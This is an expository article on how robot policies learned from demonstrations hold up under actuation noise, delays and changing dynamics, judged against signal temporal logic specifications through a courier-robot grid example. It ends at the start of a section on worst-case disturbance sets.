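# Robustness of policies learned from demonstrations to uncertain actions and changing dynamics

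## Learned policies and requirements over time

Learning from demonstrations is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task, so that engineers do not have to work out the right action for every situation. To record a demonstration, a person guides the robot's arm by hand, steers the robot with a joystick or performs the task in front of a camera. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes and is now usually a neural network. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), learning from demonstrations is also a core component in training vision-language-action models, the large robot policies that take images and a language instruction and output motor commands.

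Puranic (2024), in *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, lists incompleteness first among the limitations of learning from demonstrations. A demonstration shows behaviour from one starting configuration and under one disturbance profile, meaning the randomness in the environment and in the agent's own actions. A policy inferred from it may act unsafely if either changes. For example, recordings of driving on dry roads, however many there are, do not show how the driver would steer on ice.

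A toy problem makes this concrete. A courier robot must cross a walkway within 15 moves and never fall off. The walkway is a grid, eleven cells long and two cells wide. One row, the edge row, runs along an open drop, and the inner row runs along a wall. The robot starts at one end of the edge row and has to reach the other end of the same row. An operator demonstrates two ways across:

- Route A goes straight along the edge row and takes 10 moves, all of them on that row.
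- Route B steps to the inner row, follows it for 10 moves and steps back out. That makes 12 moves, of which only the first and the last touch the edge row.

If the motors execute every command exactly, the robot can take either route and arrive in time without falling, so the two recordings satisfy the requirement equally well.

### States, actions and runs

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment. The walkway has 23 states, one for each of its 22 cells and one for a robot that has fallen and stays fallen. An action $a$ is what the policy commands, here a move to a neighbouring cell or a wait. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. With exact execution,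 each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that, given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a policy that always picks the same action in a given state is a special case. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ that results when the policy operates. Its probability is a product:

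$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Training settles only the factor $\pi$. The factor $p$ belongs to the motors, the floor and the weather, and when it changes, the same network produces a different distribution of runs. Puranic's point about incompleteness is visible here too. A demonstration is a single draw from this product, with the demonstrator's policy in place of $\pi$ and with $p_0$ and $p$ as they happened to be on the day of the recording.

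### Three ways to obtain a policy

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as an ordinary supervised learning problem. The data are pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it. An engineer picks a network $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and a loss that measures the gap between the network's action and the demonstrator's, then adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. For a policy that outputs probabilities, a common choice is the negative log-likelihood,

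$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The method needs no reward function, no model of $p$ and no trial runs. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), it does assume that the expert acts optimally and that the correct action for any state follows from the data. The expert may also be a machine. For instance, engineers clone controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, because the trained network takes less computation to run.

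A policy with a small loss on the data can still fail at the task, because each action affects the states that come after it. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters when it runs. A network cloned from route A alone has no data for any of the eleven cells of the inner row. Policies learned from human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement learning methods could not, so the survey recommends looking for the cause of a failure in data coverage, training choices or a shift between training and deployment, rather than in supervised learning itself.

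Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the demonstrator's purpose. The algorithm searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations are optimal, then computes a policy that maximises this reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy reproduces the expert's right turn at a certain junction but has no demonstration to follow at a junction the expert never visited. An inferred reward may give higher value to roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere. However, demonstrations do not uniquely determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. On the walkway, route A is optimal both for a robot that is penalised for every move and for one that is rewarded for staying near the drop.

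Researchers have dealt with the ambiguity by adding a criterion, such as preferring the least committal reward that fits the data. Apprenticeship learning, a variant, avoids identifying the reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with a weight vector of length at most 1. If the learned policy's expected discounted feature totals are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then its expected return is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. But these totals are averages over runs, so they depend on $p$, and the bound is guaranteed only for the dynamics in which the algorithm computed them.

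Reinforcement learning can do without a demonstrator, but somebody has to supply the reward. The agent tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts its policy so as to maximise the expected return $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\big]$. Many algorithms work by estimating the optimal value of each state, which satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

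In words, the value of a state is the largest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The algorithm does not need to know $p$, because it can estimate the right-hand side from observed transitions. But it does have to explore, which can be costly or dangerous on a physical robot. The reward is also hard to write. Puranic warns of reward hacking, where a policy earns a badly designed reward by behaving unsafely or without finishing the task.

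### Temporal logic

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) say in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that rewards and demonstrations, as ways to convey what a robot should do, come with no guarantee and cannot concisely and formally express complex tasks that extend over time. A temporal specification is a formula that is true or false of a whole run.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates back to work by Pnueli in 1977, builds formulas from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". The connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "implies" ($\Rightarrow$) combine these statements, and temporal operators specify when they hold. The formula $G\,\varphi$ ("always") is true when $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, and $F\,\varphi$ ("eventually") is true when $\varphi$ holds at some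 step, now or later. The formula $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ ("until") is true when $\varphi_2$ holds at some step and $\varphi_1$ holds at every step before it. Operators can be nested to express richer patterns, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists several for robots. The formula $G F\,\textit{charger}$ means that the robot returns to its charger again and again, and $G(\textit{request} \Rightarrow F\,\textit{response})$ means that it eventually answers every request. The order of the symbols matters, since $G\,\neg\textit{fallen}$ rules out any fall, whereas $\neg G\,\textit{fallen}$ is true if the robot is upright for even one step.

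LTL has no clock, so a courier that arrives after a year still satisfies "eventually". Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, attaches a time interval to each operator. It also replaces the atomic propositions with inequalities $\mu(s) \ge 0$, where $\mu$ is a real-valued function of the state such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The definitions, in the form that Tumova and colleagues use, are these:

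| Formula | Reading | True at time $t$ when |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu \ge 0$ | predicate | $\mu(s_t) \ge 0$ |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at every time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at one or more times from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ | until | $\varphi_2$ is true at some time $t''$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every time from $t$ up to but not including $t''$ |

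"Until" is the only basic temporal operator among them. "Eventually $\varphi$" is shorthand for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is shorthand for "not eventually not $\varphi$". A run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at time 0. STL also has a signed score for a run, called the robustness margin, but the true-or-false reading is enough to state the courier's task.

On the walkway, time counts moves. Let $d(s)$ be the distance from the centre of the robot's cell to the brink, in cell widths: 0.5 on the edge row, 1.5 on the inner row and, by convention, −0.5 after a fall. Let $g(s)$ be 0.5 minus the number of moves still needed to reach the goal. It equals 0.5 at the goal and is negative in every other cell, and a fallen robot gets a negative value too. The specification is

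$$\varphi = F_{[0,15]}\big(g(s_t) \ge 0\big) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,15]}\big(d(s_t) \ge 0\big).$$

A robot that reaches the goal early stays there until the 15 moves are over. Route A satisfies the "eventually" part at time 10 and route B at time 12, and both satisfy the "always" part throughout.

Puranic works through a similar case on a six-by-six grid, where the robot must reach a goal cell within 9 steps and stay at least one cell away from a set of red cells. One of the two demonstrations reaches the goal but passes through red cells, so it satisfies the "eventually" formula and violates the "always" formula. The other satisfies both, so the specification is enough to tell the good demonstration from the bad one. It isn't enough to tell the walkway routes apart, because they differ only in runs that nobody recorded.

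### What the current state leaves out

The reward in a Markov decision process depends on the current state and action, but whether a temporal specification is satisfied depends on the whole run, and the current state may not contain enough information about that run. In the simplest case, from *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a robot must visit region A before region B. Whether it should now head for B depends on whether it has already visited A, which cannot be determined from its position. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), an agent is rewarded at the office only if it collected coffee on the way and never stepped on a decoration. An agent in the office doorway may therefore have succeeded or permanently failed, and its location is the same in both cases.

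Deadlines cause the same problem. When the courier is halfway along the edge row, five cells from the goal, going straight on takes 5 moves and the detour by the inner row takes 7. Both routes meet the deadline if 7 or more moves are left, but only the edge row does if 5 or 6 are left. The acceptable actions therefore depend on the time left as well as the cell, so a policy whose only input is the cell cannot choose correctly in both situations. This also affects cloned policies. If the demonstrator took the edge row when time was short and the detour otherwise, the data contain two conflicting actions for the same input.

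The standard fix is to add the missing information to the state. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) traces the use of temporal logic for such rewards to Bacchus and colleagues in 1996, whose formulas were evaluated over the entire sequence of states so far. For the walkway, a move counter with 16 values, from 0 to 15, is enough, and it turns 23 states into at most 368. Other specifications require a larger state space. "Eventually enter the region and stay there for $k$ steps" requires a memory of recent states, which Aksaray and colleagues provide by making each new state a list of the most recent original states. On the walkway, lists of three already allow up to $23^3 = 12{,}167$ combinations. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, consider this growth intractable for long specifications.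 They keep a more compact record of the task stages the run has reached and the corresponding clock readings.

### Why a good average is not enough

Requirements like the walkway's, to get somewhere in time and never enter a forbidden condition on the way, come up wherever a controller can hurt someone. Puranic's demonstrations include driving in a simulator and surgeons tying knots. Aksaray and colleagues consider an aerial vehicle that must visit regions in order and avoid hazardous ones. For an automated insulin pump, the forbidden condition is a dangerous level of blood sugar. A pump that gets the dose right on average can still cause lethally low blood sugar on a single night.

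The standard objective of reinforcement learning does not account for this. Gammelli and colleagues call it risk-neutral because it compares policies by their average performance. Suppose the courier gets 20 points for arriving and loses 1 point for each move. Route A takes 10 moves, but in one run out of twenty the courier falls on the last move. Route B takes 12 moves and, for simplicity, never ends in a fall. Route A scores 0.95 × 20 − 10 = 9 on average and route B scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the learner chooses route A despite the falls.

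The obvious reply is to charge for falling. It works, but the charge has to exceed 20 points before route B wins, and if route A fell only once in two hundred runs, the charge would have to exceed 380. The number that stands in for "never fall" thus depends on how often the robot falls, which is exactly what the designer does not know when conditions may change. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore make the probability of satisfying the specification the objective itself:

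$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \Pr\nolimits_{\tau \sim p_\pi}(\tau \models \varphi),$$

where $\tau \models \varphi$ means that run $\tau$ satisfies $\varphi$. They decline to maximise the average robustness margin instead, because a policy can raise that average with a few excellent runs while it violates the specification in many others. The probability does not reward such a trade. It does depend on $p$ as much as on $\pi$, so a figure obtained with one set of motors on one floor is a figure for those motors and that floor.

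## Uncertainty in actions and in the environment

In each step of its control loop, a policy receives an observation of the state and commands an action, the motors execute approximately that action, and the environment responds. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025), a collection of over sixty simulated tasks, allows disturbances at three points in this loop. Noisy or late sensor readings disturb the observation, so the policy reacts to a state that differs from the true one. Actuation disturbances replace the commanded action $a_t$ with a different executed action $a'_t$. Dynamics disturbances leave the executed action alone and change the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a')$. Observation errors are a separate subject, so from here on the policy receives the true state, and only actuation and dynamics are uncertain.

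### From the command to the executed action

Each kind of actuation uncertainty is a rule for getting $a'_t$ from $a_t$:

| Kind | Executed action $a'_t$ |
|---|---|
| Random slip | $a_t$ with probability $1-\epsilon$, otherwise another action from the list |
| Additive noise | $a_t + \varepsilon_t$, with a fresh random $\varepsilon_t$ at each step |
| Constant bias | $a_t + b$ |
| Loss of gain | $\Lambda a_t$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1 |
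| Saturation | $\min(\max(a_t, -a_{\max}),\, a_{\max})$ in each component |
| Delay of $m$ steps | $a_{t-m}$ |
| Dropped command | $a_t$ with probability $1-q$, otherwise a replacement |

Modelling errors as slips suits robots that choose from a short list of actions, as the courier does. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent takes the action it intends with probability 0.9 and two others with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. These probabilities can depend on the intended action. For example, a robot that stacks blocks may pick up the wrong one, but it is unlikely to make a mistake when told to do nothing.

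Noise and bias can perturb continuous commands. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language-action models with both, among other perturbations. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3, and the bias is a constant offset of 0.03, which represents worn actuators or joints whose zero point has drifted. The offset is smaller, but it always acts in the same direction. If nothing corrects the errors, 100 steps of bias add up to 100 × 0.03 = 3, and 100 steps of independent noise typically add up to √100 × 0.3 = 3. On longer runs, the bias typically adds up to more than the noise.

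A loss of gain can reduce a motor's thrust by a larger percentage than its speed, because thrust grows with the square of the speed. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) simulates a damaged motor that turns at 80 to 90% of the commanded speed. At 80%, the motor loses 36% of its thrust. The formula $a'_i = \lambda_i a_i + b_i$ combines gain and bias to describe several faults. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) applies it to a robot with eight thrusters. A partly blocked thruster has $\lambda_i$ below 1 and no bias, a dead one has $\lambda_i = 0$, and one whose valve has jammed open has $\lambda_i = 1$ and a positive $b_i$.

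If the gain is known to be 0.8, a policy can compensate by commanding 1.25 times as much, up to the saturation limit, beyond which larger commands have no effect. An extreme case is the jammed rudder or aileron in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which stays at a fraction between −1 and 1 of its saturation limit, whatever the command.

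The designer has to choose what the actuator does when a command is dropped. *An analytical framework for analysis and design of networked control systems* (2015) considers replacing the missing command with zero, the previous command, or an estimate. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026), every message contains inputs for the next $h$ steps, which the actuator stores in a buffer and applies in order while messages fail to arrive. If the buffer runs out, the actuator repeats the last input.

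### A different response to the same action

In the model of *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025), the state $x$ changes at the rate

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,\Lambda u + d,$$

where $u$ is the command and $\Lambda$ the loss of gain. Everything else belongs to the dynamics: $f$ is how the system moves by itself, $g$ is how strongly the executed input acts on it, and $d$ is an external disturbance. Take a cart of mass $m$ whose motor exerts a force $u$ against friction proportional to the speed $v$, while the wind exerts a force $F$. With healthy motors,

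$$m\dot v = u - c\,v + F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = -\frac{c\,v}{m},\quad g = \frac{1}{m},\quad d = \frac{F}{m}.$$

Oil on the floor changes the friction coefficient $c$, and a gust changes $F$. Extra load changes $m$, which appears in all three terms. Researchers change the same quantities in simulation. Gu and colleagues vary gravity, wind and friction as well as the robot's own body, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. Guo and colleagues apply an external force of 200 newtons to the robot for about five time steps, once every 40 to 50 steps. They classify this force as part of the environment because it does not depend on what the policy commands.

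Other moving agents are harder to put into an equation of motion. If a person takes action $h$ with probability $\rho(h \mid s,a)$, and $T$ gives the outcome of both actions together, then

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_h \rho(h \mid s,a)\; T(s' \mid s,a,h).$$

Often $\rho$ is unknown, and only the set of possible next states is known. Yu and colleagues model a human co-worker this way. After each robot move, the person may also move blocks, and the model assigns no probabilities to these choices.

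### The action kernel

Slips, noise, bias, loss of gain and saturation all fit a single description. Let $K(a' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the motors execute $a'$ when the policy commands $a$ in state $s$. This function is called a kernel. It is memoryless, because $a'$ depends only on the current state and command, plus fresh randomness. If the environment responds only to the executed action, the effective transition probability follows from adding up the ways of reaching $s'$:

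$$p_K(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} K(a' \mid s,a)\; p(s' \mid s,a').$$

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. With a known bias, gain or saturation limit, the kernel puts probability 1 on one executed action.

Suppose the courier robot's motors turn the command "forward" into a step towards the drop 5% of the time. On the edge row, the robot then advances to the next cell with probability 0.95 and falls with probability 0.05. On the inner row, the same error only moves it to the edge row. If the floor is also wet and one forward step in ten leaves the robot in place, the probabilities on the edge row become 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for advancing, 0.095 for staying and 0.05 for falling.

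The result $p_K$ is an ordinary transition function, so memoryless actuation uncertainty is a special case of transition uncertainty. If the kernel is uncertain, each candidate kernel gives one transition function, and these functions form an uncertainty set. Yu and colleagues use this reduction to turn planning with a trembling hand in otherwise deterministic environments into a standard Markov decision process. They stress that their agent errs in choosing the action, not in executing it, but the state probabilities are the same. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proves a similar reduction for an opponent who takes over the action with a fixed probability.

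### Changes that no substitute action could produce

The converse is false. For any kernel, $p_K(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is a weighted average of the distributions $p(\cdot \mid s,a')$ that the available actions produce under nominal conditions, so it assigns zero probability to any state that none of those actions can lead to.

When the courier is on the inner row, with exact execution and a dry floor, no single action can make it fall, because the edge row lies between it and the drop. If a gust can carry the robot across the edge row and over the drop in one move, "fallen" has a positive probability from the inner row, and no choice of $K$ can reproduce that. An engineer who tests route B by perturbing only its actions would therefore never see this kind of fall.

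Some changes in dynamics are equivalent to changes in actions. Without friction or wind, a cart that weighs 12.5 kg instead of 10 kg accelerates under force $u$ as the original would under $0.8u$, so the extra load has the same effect as a loss of gain. An 8 kg cart at full throttle, however, accelerates as the original would under 1.25 times the maximum force, which the original motor cannot deliver.

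*ASAP* (2025) uses such equivalents to make a simulated humanoid robot move like the real one. It adds a learned correction to the action and leaves the simulator's equations unchanged. By the argument above, this can repair only mismatches that some simulated action can reproduce. Control theorists call an uncertainty "matched" when it acts through the same channels as the input. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) lists quadrotors and cars as systems whose uncertainty is partly unmatched. A car, for instance, has no control that pushes it straight sideways.

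### Delay and pending commands

With a delay of one step, the motors execute the previous command. Suppose that in two runs the courier robot is in the same cell of the edge row and the policy commands "forward", but the previous command was "forward" in one run and "step to the inner row" in the other. The robot then moves to a different cell in each run. A kernel $K(a' \mid s,a)$ depends only on the current state and command, which are the same in both runs, so it cannot represent this difference.

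The remedy resembles the move counter that made the deadline part of the state. For a delay of $m$ steps, the new state includes the commands still waiting:

$$x_t = (s_t,\; a_{t-m},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1}).$$

At each step the oldest command takes effect, so $s_{t+1}$ follows $p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-m})$. The remaining commands move up one place, and the new command $a_t$ joins the end of the list. As *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) notes, the next physical state does not depend on the newly chosen action. The process $x_t$ is Markov again, so the usual methods apply.

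Adding recent commands to the state enlarges the state space. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a delay of $m$ moves, there are $|S|\,|A|^m$ combinations of state and recent commands, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this number grows exponentially with the delay. The courier has 23 states and five actions (four directions and waiting), so a delay of three moves gives 23 × 5³ = 2,875 states, and including the move counter multiplies that by 16. If the delay varies at random, *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) adds both the current delays and a buffer of recent commands to the state.

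The kernel is enough to model dropped commands if the actuator replaces each lost command with zero and losses are independent. It then assigns probability $1-q$ to the command and $q$ to zero. If the actuator instead repeats its last input or works through a buffer, the state must also include that input or the buffer.

### Random, fixed or adversarial

A model can represent the same crosswind in three ways, each of which justifies a different guarantee. In the random version, every move has a known chance of meeting a gust, independent of the other moves. The transition probabilities are then known, so the designer can guarantee a specific probability of satisfying the specification in that wind. This guarantee is only as reliable as the wind statistics. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider such statistics realistic for sensing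 and actuation noise, but often not for human behaviour.

Wind may instead have one strength for the whole run, which the designer does not know. This can change the probability of success even if the average frequency of gusts is the same. Suppose a gust on the edge row always blows the courier off. If each move has an independent 5% chance of a gust, route A succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one day in twenty is stormy, with a gust on every move, and the other days are calm, route A succeeds with probability 95%. In both cases 5% of first moves end in a fall, so a record of first moves alone could not distinguish them.

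Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study this situation for a finite list of candidate environments. With $\Pr_e$ for the satisfaction probability in environment $e$ and $b(e)$ for the prior probability of that environment, a policy has two possible scores:

$$\min_e \Pr\nolimits_e(\tau \models \varphi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_e b(e)\,\Pr\nolimits_e(\tau \models \varphi).$$

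A policy that succeeds 99% of the time in calm air and 70% in strong wind has a minimum success rate of 70%. If nine days in ten are calm and the rest are windy, its average success rate is 96.1%. The designer can promise 70% in either condition, or 96.1% over many days if the prior over conditions is right. As long as every environment has a positive prior, a policy that reaches 100% on one measure also reaches it on the other.

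Because the wind stays the same during a run, a policy with memory can learn about it from earlier moves, while one that depends only on the current cell cannot. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies each $b(e)$ by $p_e(s' \mid s,a)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose strong wind pushes a robot on the inner row sideways on 25% of moves and light wind on 5%, and both are equally likely at first. After one push, the probability of strong wind rises from 50% to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83%.

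Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, give a different kind of guarantee for a drone that carries a payload across a valley. They consider it too pessimistic to require success in all weather, since a rare storm may make the flight impossible. Instead, they sample weather conditions and bound the share of days on which some strategy meets the specification, for example "at least 80% of days, with 90% confidence". But they assume that the operator observes the weather before picking a strategy. A single learned policy, fixed in advance, cannot succeed on more days than strategies chosen this way, and may succeed on fewer.

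In the adversarial version, an imaginary opponent sets the wind at every move, within stated limits, to do the most harm. The designer does not need to know how often each wind condition occurs, only the limits, and can guarantee a minimum probability of success. If the chance of a gust on each move is between 0 and 10%, route A succeeds with probability at least 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, even if the chance varies from move to move. This guarantee does not cover gust chances above 10%.

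The minimum can be needlessly low when the opponent can do things that real wind cannot. A steady wind from the drop side can push the courier inwards and slow it down, and a steady wind from the wall side can push it over the edge. An opponent who chooses the wind separately in each cell can do both in one run. Badings and colleagues call it unrealistic to treat the weather as independent between a drone's possible states. Linking the choices between cells makes the worst case less pessimistic, but *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) points out that it also makes the problem harder to solve.

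## What it means to satisfy a specification under uncertainty

When commands are executed exactly, each of the courier's routes produces a single run, which either satisfies the specification or doesn't. When commands can be lost or carried out inexactly, the same policy can produce different runs, and the designer has to decide how to score them. The designer can count the runs that succeed, measure how far a run is from failing, average that distance over runs, or require success under every disturbance in a given set. These criteria can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

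### Counting the runs that succeed

This criterion is the satisfaction probability, $\Pr_{\tau\sim p_\pi}(\tau\models\varphi)$. If each move on the edge row causes a fall with probability 0.05 and slips elsewhere are harmless, route A, which has ten such moves, stays safe with probability $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, as it did with independent gusts. Route B has two such moves and stays safe with probability $0.95^2\approx 0.90$.

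Now suppose that nothing slips, but the radio link loses each command with probability 0.1, and the robot then waits for one move. Nobody falls, so only the deadline of 15 moves matters. Route A needs 10 moves and can afford 5 lost commands. Route B needs 12 and can afford 3. The probabilities of arriving in time are

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{15}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{15-k}\approx 0.998 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{15}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{15-k}\approx 0.944.$$

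Route B is more robust to slips and route A is more robust to lost commands, so which route is more robust depends on the perturbation. If both occur, and a lost command cannot cause a slip, the probabilities multiply to about 0.60 for route A and 0.85 for route B. With the same rate of lost commands, route A has the higher probability only if the chance of a slip is below about 0.7% per move.

### Measuring how far a run is from failing

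Counting gives the same credit to a run that clears the drop by a millimetre and one that clears it by a metre. The robustness margin $\rho(\varphi,\tau,t)$ distinguishes them. It follows from the structure of the formula by these rules:

| Formula | Margin at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $\mu \ge 0$ | $\mu(s_t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi,\tau,t)$ |
| $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi_1,\tau,t)$ and $\rho(\varphi_2,\tau,t)$ |
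| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the minimum of $\rho(\varphi,\tau,t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the maximum of $\rho(\varphi,\tau,t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ | the maximum, over $t''$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, of the smaller of $\rho(\varphi_2,\tau,t'')$ and the minimum of $\rho(\varphi_1,\tau,t')$ over $t \le t' < t''$ |

"Or" takes the larger of two margins. The margin of a run is the formula's margin at time 0. The run satisfies the formula if this margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. A margin of 0 doesn't determine which is the case.

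For the courier, the rules give

$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_{0\le t\le 15} g(s_t),\; \min_{0\le t\le 15} d(s_t)\Big).$$

On route A, $g$ rises from −9.5 at the start to 0.5 at the goal, and $d$ is 0.5 throughout, so the margin is min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. On route B, $d$ rises to 1.5 on the inner row, but it is 0.5 at both ends, so the margin is also 0.5. If the robot loses four commands on route B, it is still one move from the goal when time runs out. The largest value of $g$ is then −0.5, so the margin is −0.5.

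The two undisturbed runs therefore have equal margins, even though their satisfaction probabilities differ by 30 percentage points under slips. A minimum over time depends only on the worst moment of a run, not on how long the run spends near it. The margin also depends on the choice of units, because the minimum in this formula compares moves with cell widths. If the designer measured $g$ in tens of moves, both margins would drop to 0.05.

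*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on a geometric definition by Fainekos and Pappas, who measured robustness as the distance from a run to the nearest run that violates the formula. The distance between two runs is their largest separation at any time. Robustness in this sense is hard to compute, but the rules above never overstate it if each $\mu$ is the signed distance to the boundary of the region where its predicate holds. They can understate it badly, however. The formula "$x\ge 0$ or $x\le 0$" is always true, so no run violates it, yet at $x=0.1$ the rules give a margin of 0.1.

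### Averages and tails

When runs are random, so is the margin, and a designer can summarise its distribution in several ways. The expected margin is $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}[\rho(\varphi,\tau,0)]$. Risk-weighted versions look at the bad end of the distribution. The value at risk at level $\beta$ corresponds to the largest margin that at least a fraction $\beta$ of runs reach,

$$m_\beta = \max\{m : \Pr(\rho \ge m)\ge \beta\}.$$

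The conditional value at risk corresponds to the average margin over the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of runs. (Papers usually define both for the cost $-\rho$, which reverses the signs.)

A robot must reach one of two charging pads before a deadline and has time to try only one. The predicate function is the robot's distance inside the pad's edge, which is negative when the robot is outside. The near pad is 0.2 m across, and the robot always reaches its centre. The far pad is 2 m across, and the robot reaches its centre in 90% of runs and otherwise stops half a metre short of the pad's edge.

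| Criterion | Near pad | Far pad |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Expected margin (m) | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Margin reached by at least 90% of runs (m) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average margin of the worst 10% (m) | 0.10 | −0.50 |

A policy that maximises the expected margin drives to the far pad and fails one time in ten. Maximising the value at risk at the 90% level leads to the same choice, because this measure does not depend on how badly the remaining 10% of runs go. A chance constraint that requires $\varphi$ to hold with probability at least $\beta$ is equivalent to requiring that the value at risk $m_\beta$ be at least 0. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) therefore argues for measures that satisfy a set of risk axioms, such as the conditional value at risk.

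Controllers learned from demonstrations have shown a similar reversal. Lindemann and colleagues trained neural networks to steer a simulated car through a double left turn, using recordings of a conventional controller. They then added noise to the steering commands, varied the starting position and ran each network 1,000 times. The specification required the car to stay within 2.25 m of the reference path at all times. A network trained by behaviour cloning satisfied it in 97.5% of runs, with a mean margin of about 0.43 m. A second network, trained to keep the car inside a learned set of safe states, had a larger mean margin of about 0.56 m but satisfied the specification in only 86.3% of runs. The confidence intervals for the two means overlap, so it is uncertain which is larger. The calculation also treated any margin below −1.25 m as −1.25 m, which favours the controller with more failures.

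The second network's failures occurred at the start of the run. When the specification covered only the time after the first 10 seconds, this network satisfied it in all 1,000 runs, and the cloned network still satisfied it in 97.5%. The ranking therefore depended on the time interval in the formula as well as on the criterion.

In a smaller example from the same work, four paths for a delivery robot all have a margin of 0.25 when the positions of two obstacles are known. When the obstacle positions are random, the margin reached in at least 97.5% of cases ranges from −0.003 for one path to 0.249 for another. As on the walkway, tolerance of uncertainty differed even though the margins in undisturbed runs were equal.

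### Every disturbance in a set

The strictest criterion uses no probabilities. Let $w=(w_0,w_1,\dots)$ be a sequence of disturbances, $W$ the uncertainty set of sequences that the designer wants to tolerate, and $\tau_\pi(w)$ the run that results. The policy meets the criterion if

$$\tau_\pi(w)\models\varphi \quad\text{for every } w\in W.$$

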